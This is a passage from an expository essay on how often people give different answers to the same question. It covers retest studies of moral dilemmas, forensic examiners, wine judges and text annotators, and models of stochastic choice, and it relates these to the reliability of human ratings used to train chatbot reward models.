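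If a single dilemma were used to sort people into utilitarians and others, about one person in seven would change groups from one week to the next. The same data can sound more reassuring when summarised by the correlation between the first and second ratings, as psychologists often do with retests. That correlation was 0.66, and by convention they regard 0.70 as adequate. An earlier team who also got 0.66 with sacrificial dilemmas called the judgements highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that it is hard to know what such a figure means for anyone who wants to rely on a particular verdict.

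After another week, 241 of the participants returned for a third round. Between the second and third rounds, 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint. People who had moved their rating the first time had about three times the odds of moving it again, so most of the earlier changes don't look like people settling on a new view.

Two or three rounds show little about how one person's answers to one question are distributed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) repeated some questions many more times. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, given facts such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had been waiting. Six of the 60 choices in each session were repeats, disguised by swapping the patients left to right and reordering the facts.

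In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, each repeated choice between patients came up twice a session. On three easy choices, where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three hard choices, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the hard choices, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and described the patients more simply, people gave their usual answer 90% to 95% of the time on the choices that the researchers had meant to be hard, although only one of those choices divided people much.

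These percentages are higher than the 74% for labelling text, but they measure something different. Boerstler and colleagues report the share of occasions on which a person gave their usual answer, which estimates *p*, whereas 74% is the rate at which two answers match. Their measure can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin on all twenty occasions would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often.

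Putting the average score of 86% into the formula gives an agreement rate of 76%, but that assumes everyone is equally consistent. The scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points. For a given average, this spread raises the agreement rate, because people who never change their answers produce no mismatches, while even the least consistent people can be expected to match their earlier answers at least half the time. Allowing for the spread brings agreement on the hard choices to roughly 80%.

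Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with a bigger sample. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and finished at least three of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Again, six choices between kidney patients recurred, twice in each session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. Someone whose chance of departing from their usual answer is always 20% will give two different answers to the same question 32% of the time, the same rate as in the chatbot comparisons.

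The people in the analysis had kept coming back and paying attention, so if anything they were probably more consistent than those who dropped out. But they were members of the public deciding imaginary cases, and someone responsible for allocating real kidneys might take more care or have a policy to follow.

### Experts

Fingerprint examiners do have responsibility for real cases. Ulery and colleagues gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, without saying that the pairs were repeats. Each pair had one print like those left at a crime scene and one clean print from a known person. The researchers had chosen difficult pairs and knew which ones came from the same finger.

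When fingerprint examiners had correctly matched a pair of prints the first time, they matched it again in 236 of 265 cases (89%). Of the other 29 decisions, 20 changed to "no conclusion" and nine to exclusions, meaning the examiner now said the prints came from different fingers. Examiners repeated correct exclusions about as often, in 426 of 470 cases (91%), and never changed one to a match. Most of the changes were therefore about whether there was enough evidence to decide.

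The examiners had some idea which decisions they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated as medium difficulty or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult or very difficult.

A longer gap made little difference. On the preliminary question of whether a print was good enough to identify anyone, examiners gave the same answer 92% of the time when they saw the print again within days, and 90% after seven months.

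Examiners repeated their errors much less often than their correct decisions. Ulery and colleagues retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly excluded a true match, and the examiner made the same mistake in 68 of them (30%). This rate could arise if those 68 were fixed misreadings and the rest were slips, or if an examiner had a steady 30% chance of getting each of these pairs wrong. In the second case, asking the examiner several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of the errors.

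Wine judges often give the same wine different scores. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008 by including three samples from the same bottle in a flight of 30 wines. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold. The remaining 80% also varied, but less widely, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

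Three scores are less likely to match than two. Even with only two medal groups, a judge who picked their usual group 80% of the time would put all three samples in the same group only 52% of the time. The judges at the competition did so much less often. Fatigue may explain part of this, since they could taste 150 or more wines in a day. The organisers planned to cut the number to as few as 75, and to drop judges who were inconsistent year after year.

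Ashton (2000) reviewed the research on retests of professional judgement and found most of it in four areas: medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management, and business. The studies varied so much in design and quality, and average reliability differed so much between areas, that he called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Researchers have since studied other fields. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), for example, examined inconsistency in experts' estimates of how much effort a software project will take. But there is still no established figure for how often experts typically change their answers, and the difference in consistency between fingerprint and wine judgements suggests that there may not be a typical rate.

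### What an agreement rate leaves open

The formula gives *p* ≈ 0.85 for an agreement of 75% if every item is equally uncertain. Suppose instead that a person is certain about half of the items and tosses a coin for the other half. They repeat their answer on all of the first half and on 50% of the second, so their overall agreement is also ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. Someone with *p* ≈ 0.85 on every item has a usual answer to each and sometimes departs from it, whereas the coin-tosser has no usual answer to half of them. A designer would want to treat these two people very differently, but can't tell them apart by their agreement rate.

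Asking a third time doesn't help tell the two people apart. The chance that two answers match is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that three all match is 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*), so both rates depend on the same average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items. For both people, all three answers match on 62.5% of items. With four askings, all the answers match on 53% of items for the first person and 56% for the second, which is still a small difference. Twenty askings make them easy to tell apart, because the first person gives their usual answer about 17 times on every item, while the second gives it 20 times on some items and 10 to 12 times on most of the others.

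The text-labelling data count against the possibility that the unevenness comes from differences between people. A group in which half never changed their answers and half tossed coins would also score 75%, but the sixteen annotators' rates of agreement with themselves ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. The standard deviation of those rates was 4.3 points, and with 200 items each, chance alone would have produced about 3 points.

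The rate at which people repeated their own answers varied more between items than luck would explain if every item had been equally uncertain. Sixteen people answered each item twice, so luck alone would have given these rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If people had been certain about half the items and had answered the rest by coin toss, it would have been about 26. The actual figure was 16, between these two cases. The researchers left out texts that everyone found easy, so a more ordinary selection would probably fall closer to the second case.

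Fingerprint examiners were more consistent on some pairs of prints than on others. Among 389 pairs from the same finger, they had initially been unanimous on 257 about whether to declare a match. On the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on only two of those 257 pairs, but on 44 of the other 132. An overall rate of around 90% therefore describes hardly any individual pair, because it averages a large group on which examiners almost never change their minds with a smaller one on which they often do. The kidney choices divided in the same way, into easy ones with *p* near 1 and hard ones with *p* around 0.86. Even the 0.86 was an average over people who never changed their answer and people who chose almost at random.

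The shape of the distribution also limits how well any machine can predict a person. The best possible predictor always picks the person's usual answer. It would be right 85% of the time about the first imaginary person, but only 75% of the time about the second, because nothing can predict a coin toss. For two-way choices with an agreement rate of *A*, the maximum accuracy is between *A* and ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1)). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, and people repeated their own strong preferences 73.9% of the time. That puts the maximum between about 74% and 85%, so the model may have anywhere from about one to twelve points left to gain. The small number of repeats makes this range even less certain.

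## How much of the disagreement between people is each person's own inconsistency

Two annotators can label a quarter of texts differently without any lasting difference between them. Suppose they have the same usual label for every text, and each gives it 85% of the time. They differ whenever exactly one of them departs from it, which happens 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the time. If either labelled the texts again, they would differ from their own earlier labels just as often. In general, two people whose answers follow the same distribution disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with themselves.

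People change about one label in four when they see the same text again, so this inconsistency alone could explain a 25% disagreement rate between annotators. Different values or different readings of the text may still contribute, but the rate alone can't show that they do.

### Populations that look the same until someone asks twice

Imagine three large populations answering one yes-or-no question.

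| Population | Yes answers | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Half say yes 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 48% | 30% |
| 60% always say yes, 40% always say no | 60% | 48% | 0% |

A survey that asks each person once gets the same result from all three. They differ only in the last column, which requires asking people again.

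Let *p* be the probability that a particular person says yes. Two answers from that person differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Answers from two people picked at random differ with probability 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average of *p* over the population. Averaging the first quantity over everyone and subtracting it from the second leaves

disagreement between people − disagreement within people = 2 Var(*p*).

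The right-hand side is twice the variance of *p* across people, so it measures the size of their lasting differences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove an equivalent result, and also that no test using only single anonymous answers can reliably tell such populations apart, however many answers it has. With more than two possible answers, the gap is the sum of the variances of each answer's probability.

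A variance can't be negative, so people can't on average agree with each other more than they agree with themselves, unless they all change their minds together between the two rounds, as they might after a major news story.

In a fourth population, one person in five always says yes, and the other four have no view but must answer, so they toss a coin. Again 60% of answers are yes and two people disagree 48% of the time. People disagree with themselves 40% of the time, so most of them appear to change their minds, although they have no opinion. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated answers alone can't reveal this lack of opinion, and that researchers also have to let people abstain.

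People answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their own answers months earlier. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

### Text labels and handwriting

Abercrombie and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement on the same texts, with the same sixteen annotators.

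| Task | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

After two weeks, these annotators disagreed with their own earlier judgements about three quarters as often as they disagreed with each other. The difference, 7.5 percentage points, reflects lasting differences between people. It was largest for entailment, at 14 points, and about 6 for offensiveness and sentiment. The researchers had expected people to have more stable personal views about offensiveness and sentiment than about logic. The experiment used few texts and annotators, so a larger one could easily change the order of the tasks. Ordinary texts, which divide people less, may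 also change the share of disagreement that comes from people's own inconsistency.

Reading the texts cannot replace a second round of labelling. Two language researchers read the items that had caused disagreement and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. On two of the four tasks they agreed with each other barely more often than chance, and their marks did not predict how stable the labels were.

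Lasting differences between people are larger among handwriting examiners. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, asked 86 examiners whether pairs of documents had the same writer, on a five-step scale from "written" to "not written". Examiners changed their own conclusion in 32% of 620 repeats, and two different examiners gave different conclusions 59.6% of the time, so the within-person share of disagreement is 32/59.6, or 54%. The figure is rough because the repeats covered only 20 of the 180 sets of documents.

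Some of the lasting difference between examiners came from how they used the scale. Of the 70 who completed at least 50 comparisons, 25 left at least one of its five steps unused. One gave only definite verdicts, while another answered "no conclusion" 71% of the time. Contradictions between "written" and "not written" were rare, at about 1% whether the two verdicts came from the same examiner or from different ones.

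Errors also depended to some extent on the examiner. Examiners who had wrongly declared that two documents had the same writer repeated the error in 8 of 20 cases (40%), whereas other examiners made the same error 7.9% of the time. Seven of the eight repeated errors involved the handwriting of twins, which also misled other examiners more often, so the comparison exaggerates how much the errors depended on the examiner.

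### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) divides unwanted variation in judgements into three kinds, two of which are lasting differences between judges. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Stable pattern noise arises because judges react differently to particular cases. For example, a judge who is severe in general may be easy on fraud. The third kind, occasion noise, is the variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case from day to day.

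Let *L*, *S* and *O* be the variances due to level, stable pattern and occasion. If they are independent, the variance of single answers to one case, given by people picked at random, is

*V* = *L* + *S* + *O*.

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer radiotherapy, gives the formula as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where pattern noise includes occasion noise. The terms are squared because the book measures noise as a standard deviation.

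Suppose *L* = 4, *S* = 9 and *O* = 4, so that *V* = 17. Averaging one person's answers from four unrelated days divides only the occasion variance by four, which leaves 4 + 9 + 4/4 = 14. Averaging one answer from each of four people divides all three variances by four, which leaves 17/4 = 4.25. Averaging more answers from one person can never bring the variance below 13, while averaging one answer from each of two people brings it down to 8.5. These figures hold only if people answer independently, so they don't apply to a committee whose members discuss the question first.

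Researchers can often estimate *L* but not separate *S* from *O*. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?*. On a seven-point scale, a reviewer's score differed from the application's mean score by 0.57 points on average. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in that distance.

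That percentage reflects how much reviewers differ in their typical distance from the mean, not how much level noise there is. If half the reviewers always scored a point too high and the other half a point too low, all of them would typically be about equally far from the mean, so the reviewer component would be close to zero despite a lot of level noise. Hesselberg and colleagues measured level noise more directly by adjusting each reviewer's scores to remove leniency and strictness. Average disagreement fell by only about 1.5%, so most of it was about particular applications. The data don't show whether a reviewer would have scored the same application differently a month later, because each reviewer scored an application only once.

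*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) has the same limit. It examined labels for questions used to test AI systems, such as whether the sentence "He drinks milk" is plausible. Noise in the labels moved the estimated performance of ChatGPT by more than four percent, and that of people by almost ten percent in some cases. But each annotator labelled each item at most once, so the researchers couldn't separate occasion noise from other noise. They also redefined pattern noise as how much the spread of labels on each item varies between items. This measure is zero when everyone agrees on every item, as they intended, but also when annotators split evenly on every item.

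### Asking again or asking someone else

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler compared averaging two guesses from the same person with averaging guesses from different people. They asked people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Adding an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, and adding one made three weeks later improved it about a third as much.

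A later replication did not find the benefit of waiting, but *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) did, in a far larger data set of nearly 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain. In three successive years, visitors guessed how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, with a €100,000 prize for the closest guess. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Because a few guesses were enormous, the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale. In 2013 the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two.

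Some of that improvement came from people learning between guesses. To remove it, van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each person's guesses in random order. They then calculated how many different people they would need to match an unlimited number of guesses from one person. If τ² is the variance of lasting differences between people and σ² is the variance within a person, the number is

(τ² + σ²)/τ² = 1 + σ²/τ².

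In the worked example above, the average of endless guesses from one person is as accurate as the average of single guesses from 17/13, or about 1.3, people. For the casino's more frequent guessers, the figure was between 1.46 and 1.57, so endless guesses from one person were less accurate than one guess from each of two people. The variance from lasting differences between people was therefore about twice the within-person variance, and people's own inconsistency made up about a third of the variance between single guesses.

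The share rose with the time between guesses. Two guesses from the same person had a correlation above 0.8 when entered together, but about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. For unlimited delays, the researchers put the equivalent number of people at 1.75 to 1.99, which raises the within-person share to between 43% and 50%. People chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. But slow drift in people's guesses would produce the same pattern. A researcher who repeats a question after an hour can mistake a view that lasts all afternoon for a fixed trait, when repeating it after a month would show inconsistency.

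Neither kind of averaging removes an error that everyone shares. In 2015 the average of all 407,622 guesses (the geometric mean, which is usual for such lopsided data) was 86% too high.

The text labels are at the other end of the range, with a within-person share of 77%, so unlimited answers from one annotator would be worth as much as one answer each from about 4.4 people. The difference from the casino is plausible, since a person who misjudges the volume of a glass will probably misjudge it every time, while the same reader can give different labels to a text chosen for being hard to classify.

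### What agreement between raters of AI outputs leaves open

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the people who ranked its outputs for training agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They did not report how often those people agreed with themselves. In the small retest of chatbot preferences described earlier, people repeated their choice 68% of the time. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless because the tasks and answer options differed. But if InstructGPT's raters had matched their own rankings close to 73% of the time, there would have been almost no lasting differences between them.

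How to handle disagreement between raters depends on whether it comes from their own inconsistency or from settled differences in preference. Saravanan and colleagues distinguish averaging out the noise, which suits the first case, from personalising the model, which suits the second. A company that personalised its chatbot to inconsistent raters would be fitting each user's model to random variation in that user's ratings.

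More elaborate statistics don't resolve the ambiguity. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews the measures that language researchers use and warns that scores from different measures or tasks are not always comparable. One of the most flexible measures, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. If every question on a long list gets 60% yes answers, two people disagree 48% of the time, whether everyone wavers or everyone is settled. That is exactly the rate expected by chance, so alpha is zero in both cases. Alpha therefore can't distinguish people who would never change an answer from people who choose at random with a bias towards yes.

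Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model could reach, a practice that James reports others have criticised. A model can score higher than the agreement rate. Suppose two people agree 52% of the time on a yes-or-no question. This can happen if everyone wavers, each answering yes 60% of the time, or if everyone is settled, with 60% of people always answering yes and the rest always answering no. In the first case, a model that always predicts yes is right 60% of the time, and no model can do better. In the second, a model that knows who is answering could be right every time.

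A measure of agreement between raters can also depend on how much the items they rate differ. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items. Among the four funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, the Foundation Dam had the lowest average disagreement, at 0.54 points, and the lowest intraclass correlation, at 0.18. Its applications received similar scores, so there was little difference between them for reviewers to detect.

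### Which answers to collect, and whose approval they measure

To separate the sources, researchers need several people to each answer several questions on more than one occasion. Differences between a person's answers to the same question give *O*. Differences between people's averages across many questions give *L*, and the lasting differences on each question that remain after accounting for *L* give *S*. The occasions should be far enough apart for people to forget their answers and for their mood to change, and researchers should report the gap, since the casino data show how much the results depend on it. People also need a way to say that they have no view.

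Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers on a smaller subset of the data, so most of it can still be single answers. A simple calculation suggests that about 450 independent pairs of repeated answers are enough to estimate an average self-disagreement rate of 25% across many questions to within four percentage points. Estimating the rate separately for each question would take about 450 pairs per question.

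Even a complete set of repeated ratings would not explain the lasting differences between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who score chatbot responses for helpfulness. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may be perfectly consistent, and they would keep disagreeing even if they valued the same things. Detecting a difference in interpretation requires asking several questions about the same quality, or asking the raters what they took it to mean.

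The designer must also decide which variation to average over. Suppose Arthur can use four answers about an action, and the variances are 4, 9 and 4 as before. If Hugh is an ordinary member of the population, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| What Arthur is trying to estimate | Four answers from Hugh, on separate days | One answer from each of four other people |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh's own average rating | 1 | 17.25 |
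| The average rating across everyone | 14 | 4.25 |

The other people are a poor guide to Hugh's approval because his lasting difference from the population adds a variance of 13 to their 4.25. Averaging over people treats that difference as noise, but an assistant that is supposed to serve Hugh needs to account for it, because it distinguishes his approval from other people's.

A designer who asks for "human approval" could mean any of these. In the population where half the people approve an action 90% of the time and the other half approve it 30% of the time, Hugh's own approval rate is either 90% or 30%, depending on which half he belongs to. Counting each person once, by their usual answer, gives 50% approval. Counting every answer from everyone gives 60%. A rule that requires a majority would block the action at 50% and allow it at 60%.

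## Why one person's answers vary

Suppose the designer has decided that only Hugh's approval counts, and Hugh approved the contract 70 of the 100 times he was asked and rejected it the other 30. The rejections might be mistakes, they might come from a doubt that occurs to him only on some days, or he might have no view of the contract. The designer can't sensibly choose how to summarise his answers without some idea of which is true. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have proposed five main explanations.

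### A fixed preference with errors

On the simplest account, Hugh has one settled preference and sometimes fails to report it. He may misread a line or press the wrong button. If such slips happen at a constant rate, they should be as common on easy questions as on hard ones.

Slips can explain only some of the variation in a person's answers. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, asked Americans for their views on government policies and what they had in mind as they answered. In about 5% of cases, a person's remarks overwhelmingly supported one side but the recorded answer was for the other. Either the person misspoke or the interviewer wrote the answer down wrongly, and the person usually returned to the expected side in the next interview. A 5% slip rate would make two answers match about 90% of the time, well above the 74% found for text labels.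 A constant slip rate also cannot explain why people were much more consistent on easy choices between kidney patients than on hard ones.

A better model lets the error rate depend on the question. Let *u*(*x*) be the value, or utility, that Hugh places on option *x*. He chooses *x* over *y* when

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) + ε > 0,

where ε is a random error with a fixed spread. Economists call this a Fechnerian model, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. Errors are common when the two options are nearly equal in value and rare when they are far apart.

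The drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, suggests that the noise arises as a person accumulates evidence. The evidence builds up in small steps, each combining a constant push towards the better option with a random jolt. The person answers when the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold. If the options are close in value, the push is weak, so the person takes longer and reaches the wrong threshold more often.

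*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people choose less consistently when the options are closer in value to them. In the study, 103 participants chose between 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each in random order. The researchers estimated each person's utilities from choices between 20 other pairs, so that the choices being checked for consistency didn't also determine the estimates. All but three participants were inconsistent at least once, though people made the same choice all four times in 81% of cases. They were less consistent when the options were closer in estimated utility, as the model predicts.

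However, the inconsistent choices may not have been errors, because the formula works just as well if ε is a real but temporary change in what the person wants.

### Random utility

In a random-utility model, Hugh always chooses what he prefers, but his preferences change from one occasion to the next. The probability that he chooses *x* is the probability of drawing a utility function that ranks *x* highest. If he wants the contract signed exactly when he is rested, and he is rested on 70% of occasions, he approves it with probability 0.7 without making a mistake. The distribution over utility functions plays the same role as the reference distribution of states.

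In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the difference in value between two options varies from moment to moment along a normal curve. On his model, Hugh approves 70% of the time if approval is better on average by 0.52 standard deviations. R. Duncan Luce's choice rule, from the 1950s, is simpler to calculate. Each option has a positive weight *v*, and

P(*x* over *y*) = *v*(*x*)/(*v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*)).

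If approving has weight 7 and rejecting has weight 3, Hugh approves with probability 7/10. Writing each weight as *e*ʳ, where *r* is a score, turns the rule into the logistic formula

P(*x* over *y*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))).

Hugh's two scores then differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A difference of 3 would make him approve about 95% of the time.

Developers commonly use this formula to train reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's responses from people's comparisons. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show that if a person chooses by Luce's rule, the best-fitting reward model recovers the person's scores up to a constant. They call a mismatch between the assumed rule and how the person actually chooses "annotator misspecification", and show that it can produce a badly tuned chatbot.

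Unlike plain error, random utility predicts that nobody will choose a lottery that is certain to pay less, provided every utility function in the distribution increases with money. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students ten questions, each a choice between lotteries, and repeated each question three times with other questions in between. The roll of a four-sided die determined what each lottery paid. In three of the questions, one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every roll. Only five students changed their answer to any of those three questions, while 90% changed their answer to at least one of the four hardest.

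One comparison from the experiment suggests that closeness in value isn't all that matters. No student wavered between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103, but 45% wavered between two risky lotteries whose average payouts differed by about the same amount, 5.5 tokens. A defender of the error model could reply that certain sums are easier to compare, so the noise is smaller, but then the spread of the noise is no longer fixed.

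Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment and found that 24% of participants were inconsistent on questions where one lottery was obviously better. So at least some people make plain errors, and random utility can't be the whole explanation.

The other prediction, called regularity, is that adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing one that was already there, because a new option can only replace an old favourite. Suppose Hugh can also ask for amendments, and Luce's rule gives that option a weight of 5. His probability of approving falls from 7/10 to 7/15, and that of rejecting from 3/10 to 3/15. Experimenters have often found violations of regularity, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deliberately Stochastic*. In the compromise effect, for example, an option becomes more popular when a new alternative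 makes it the middle choice.

### No opinion

Hugh may have no preference to report. If the form requires an answer, he may press "approve" seven times in ten because that button is closer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

The idea comes from Philip Converse's 1964 analysis of interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Converse proposed a model in which some people have perfectly stable opinions and the rest answer at random. If the stable share is *s* and the others toss fair coins, the agreement rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 0.65 gives *s* = 0.30.

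Even three matching answers don't show that a person has an opinion, because a quarter of the coin-tossers will give the same answer three times by chance. With *s* = 0.30, these lucky coin-tossers make up 17.5% of the population, so more than a third of the people who look perfectly stable have no opinion.

If the model is right, the time between two interviews shouldn't affect how well the answers in one predict the answers in the other. If people were gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did. Converse found that the 1956 answers predicted them just as well. His model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. He had picked that question because he expected that few people had an opinion on it and that little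 had happened to change anyone's mind. The model fitted less well on the other questions. He also found that people who had brought up a subject without prompting gave much more stable answers about it.

But correlations would also not weaken with time if people held settled opinions and reported them with new errors each time. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that this had happened, and that the errors came largely from vague questions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to dispute the claim that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, arguing in part that the answers of a person with a real attitude can still vary somewhat.

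When Zaller and Feldman asked people what came to mind about an issue before taking their answer, nearly everyone had something to say. People made about four relevant comments each, and even the least informed usually made one or two. This counts against the idea that most people's minds are blank, although people can talk about a subject without having a view on it.

### Considerations that come to mind

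A person can have many relevant thoughts without having combined them into a verdict. On this account, Hugh forms an answer when someone asks, using whichever considerations occur to him at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who wrote about "the construction of preference" in 1995, and the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that people sample from a store of mixed considerations.

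People's answers depend on the form of the question, which is one sign that they construct preferences. They may choose A over B but rate B higher. They also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate.

A simple sampling model produces Hugh's record. Suppose he has ten considerations about the contract, of which seven favour signing and three oppose it. If he goes by the first one that comes to mind, he approves with probability 0.7. If he thinks of three different ones and follows the majority, he approves with probability 98/120, or about 0.82. If he goes through all ten, he always approves. The model predicts that his answers will become more consistent when he thinks for longer, and that an interviewer can change them by reminding him of the penalty clause.

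Zaller and Feldman collected people's reasons as well as their answers. They interviewed 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 of them again about a month later. One schoolteacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June he wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and he didn't mention education. Over the two interviews, about two thirds of the people asked for their thoughts before answering gave reasons on both sides of a given issue.

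People whose reasons stayed the same tended to keep the same answer. In all 36 cases with the greatest overlap between a person's reasons in May and June, the answer was the same both times. Even when none of the reasons recurred, 73% to 89% of answers were still the same, depending on the issue.

The direction of cause is uncertain. A person who has changed sides for some other reason will naturally give new reasons when asked to explain, and discussing an issue may itself create conflict. One respondent gave much the same conflicting reasons in both interviews and still switched sides. Zaller and Feldman's evidence favoured the idea that a single dominant consideration settles each answer, but they didn't think it was conclusive.

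### Deliberate mixing

Hugh may also vary his answers on purpose. To test for this, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same students seven of their ten questions again, three times in a row, and told them beforehand that the questions would repeat. The students' moods were unlikely to change between one screen and the next, and nobody could have forgotten their last answer. Yet 71% of the students gave different answers to at least one question, almost always a hard one.

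At the end, the researchers asked students who had switched to explain why. Two assistants read the replies and agreed on how to classify 52 of the students. Of these, 41 had switched deliberately and six had changed their minds. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

The time students took also suggests that they planned their repeat answers in advance. On the hard questions, they typically spent seven seconds on the first answer and two seconds on each repeat, which is about how long they needed to move the mouse. Earlier in the experiment, 29% of students paid at least once for a computer to toss a coin for them.

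Students also switched answers when the stakes were larger and when the choice wasn't a gamble. The researchers asked each student the same question three times in a row. Half of the 26 students choosing between lotteries with ten times the stakes of the small gambles switched, as did 34% of the 47 choosing between payments now and later, and 42% of the 57 choosing between an equal and an unequal division of money.

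Someone who only wants the highest expected utility gains nothing by mixing options, because a mixture's expected utility lies between those of the options in it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore assume that a person can prefer a mixture to either option alone. In one version of their theory, the person has several utility functions and judges each prospect by the one least favourable to it.

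In a simplified version of Hugh's decision, approving the contract is worth 3 commercially and 0 legally, while rejecting it is worth 0 commercially and 7 legally. If he judges each option by the lower of its two values, both are worth 0. But if he approves with probability 0.7, the expected commercial value is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the expected legal value is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Any other probability would put one of these values below 2.1, so he prefers to randomise 70/30.

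Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone who mixes for this kind of reason, and not just to break ties, must violate regularity somewhere. Suppose Hugh can also approve an amended contract worth 2 on both views. With all three options available, he never chooses it, because mixing between approving the original and rejecting it is worth 2.1. If he can no longer reject, he can't balance the two views, so he always chooses the amended contract. Removing an option lowers his probability of approving the original from 0.7 to 0, which can't happen under random utility.

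It is much less clear whether people deliberately mix their answers when they don't know that a question will recur. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people will mix when the option is obvious, though they note that announcing the repeats may have suggested to students that they should vary their answers. They dispute that deliberate mixing explains ordinary inconsistency. In their first experiment, people could pick an urn whose four balls set the chance of getting each lottery, so anyone who had been mixing when asked the same question four times could choose the same proportions directly. The proportions people chose did not match those in their repeated answers. In another experiment, with 221 participants, people took a coin toss only 4.5% of the time when they had to pay for it.

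The two teams also disagree about when people mix. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people chose to toss a coin more often when the researchers halved all the payouts, which brought the options closer in value. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* found that most people mixed in most questions, even across very wide ranges of value.

Adamo and Coricelli looked for signs of planning by tracking how people moved the mouse. A path that bends towards the option not chosen suggests the person is torn. When repeats of a question came in a row, the bend shrank sharply after the first answer, as we would expect of someone carrying out a plan. When the repeats were far apart, the bend stayed about the same. The researchers think people were balancing their answers over time, but someone who found the question equally hard each time might move the mouse the same way.

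The annotators who labelled the same texts two weeks apart are much more like the people whose questions were spaced out, so there is little reason to think most of them varied their labels on purpose.

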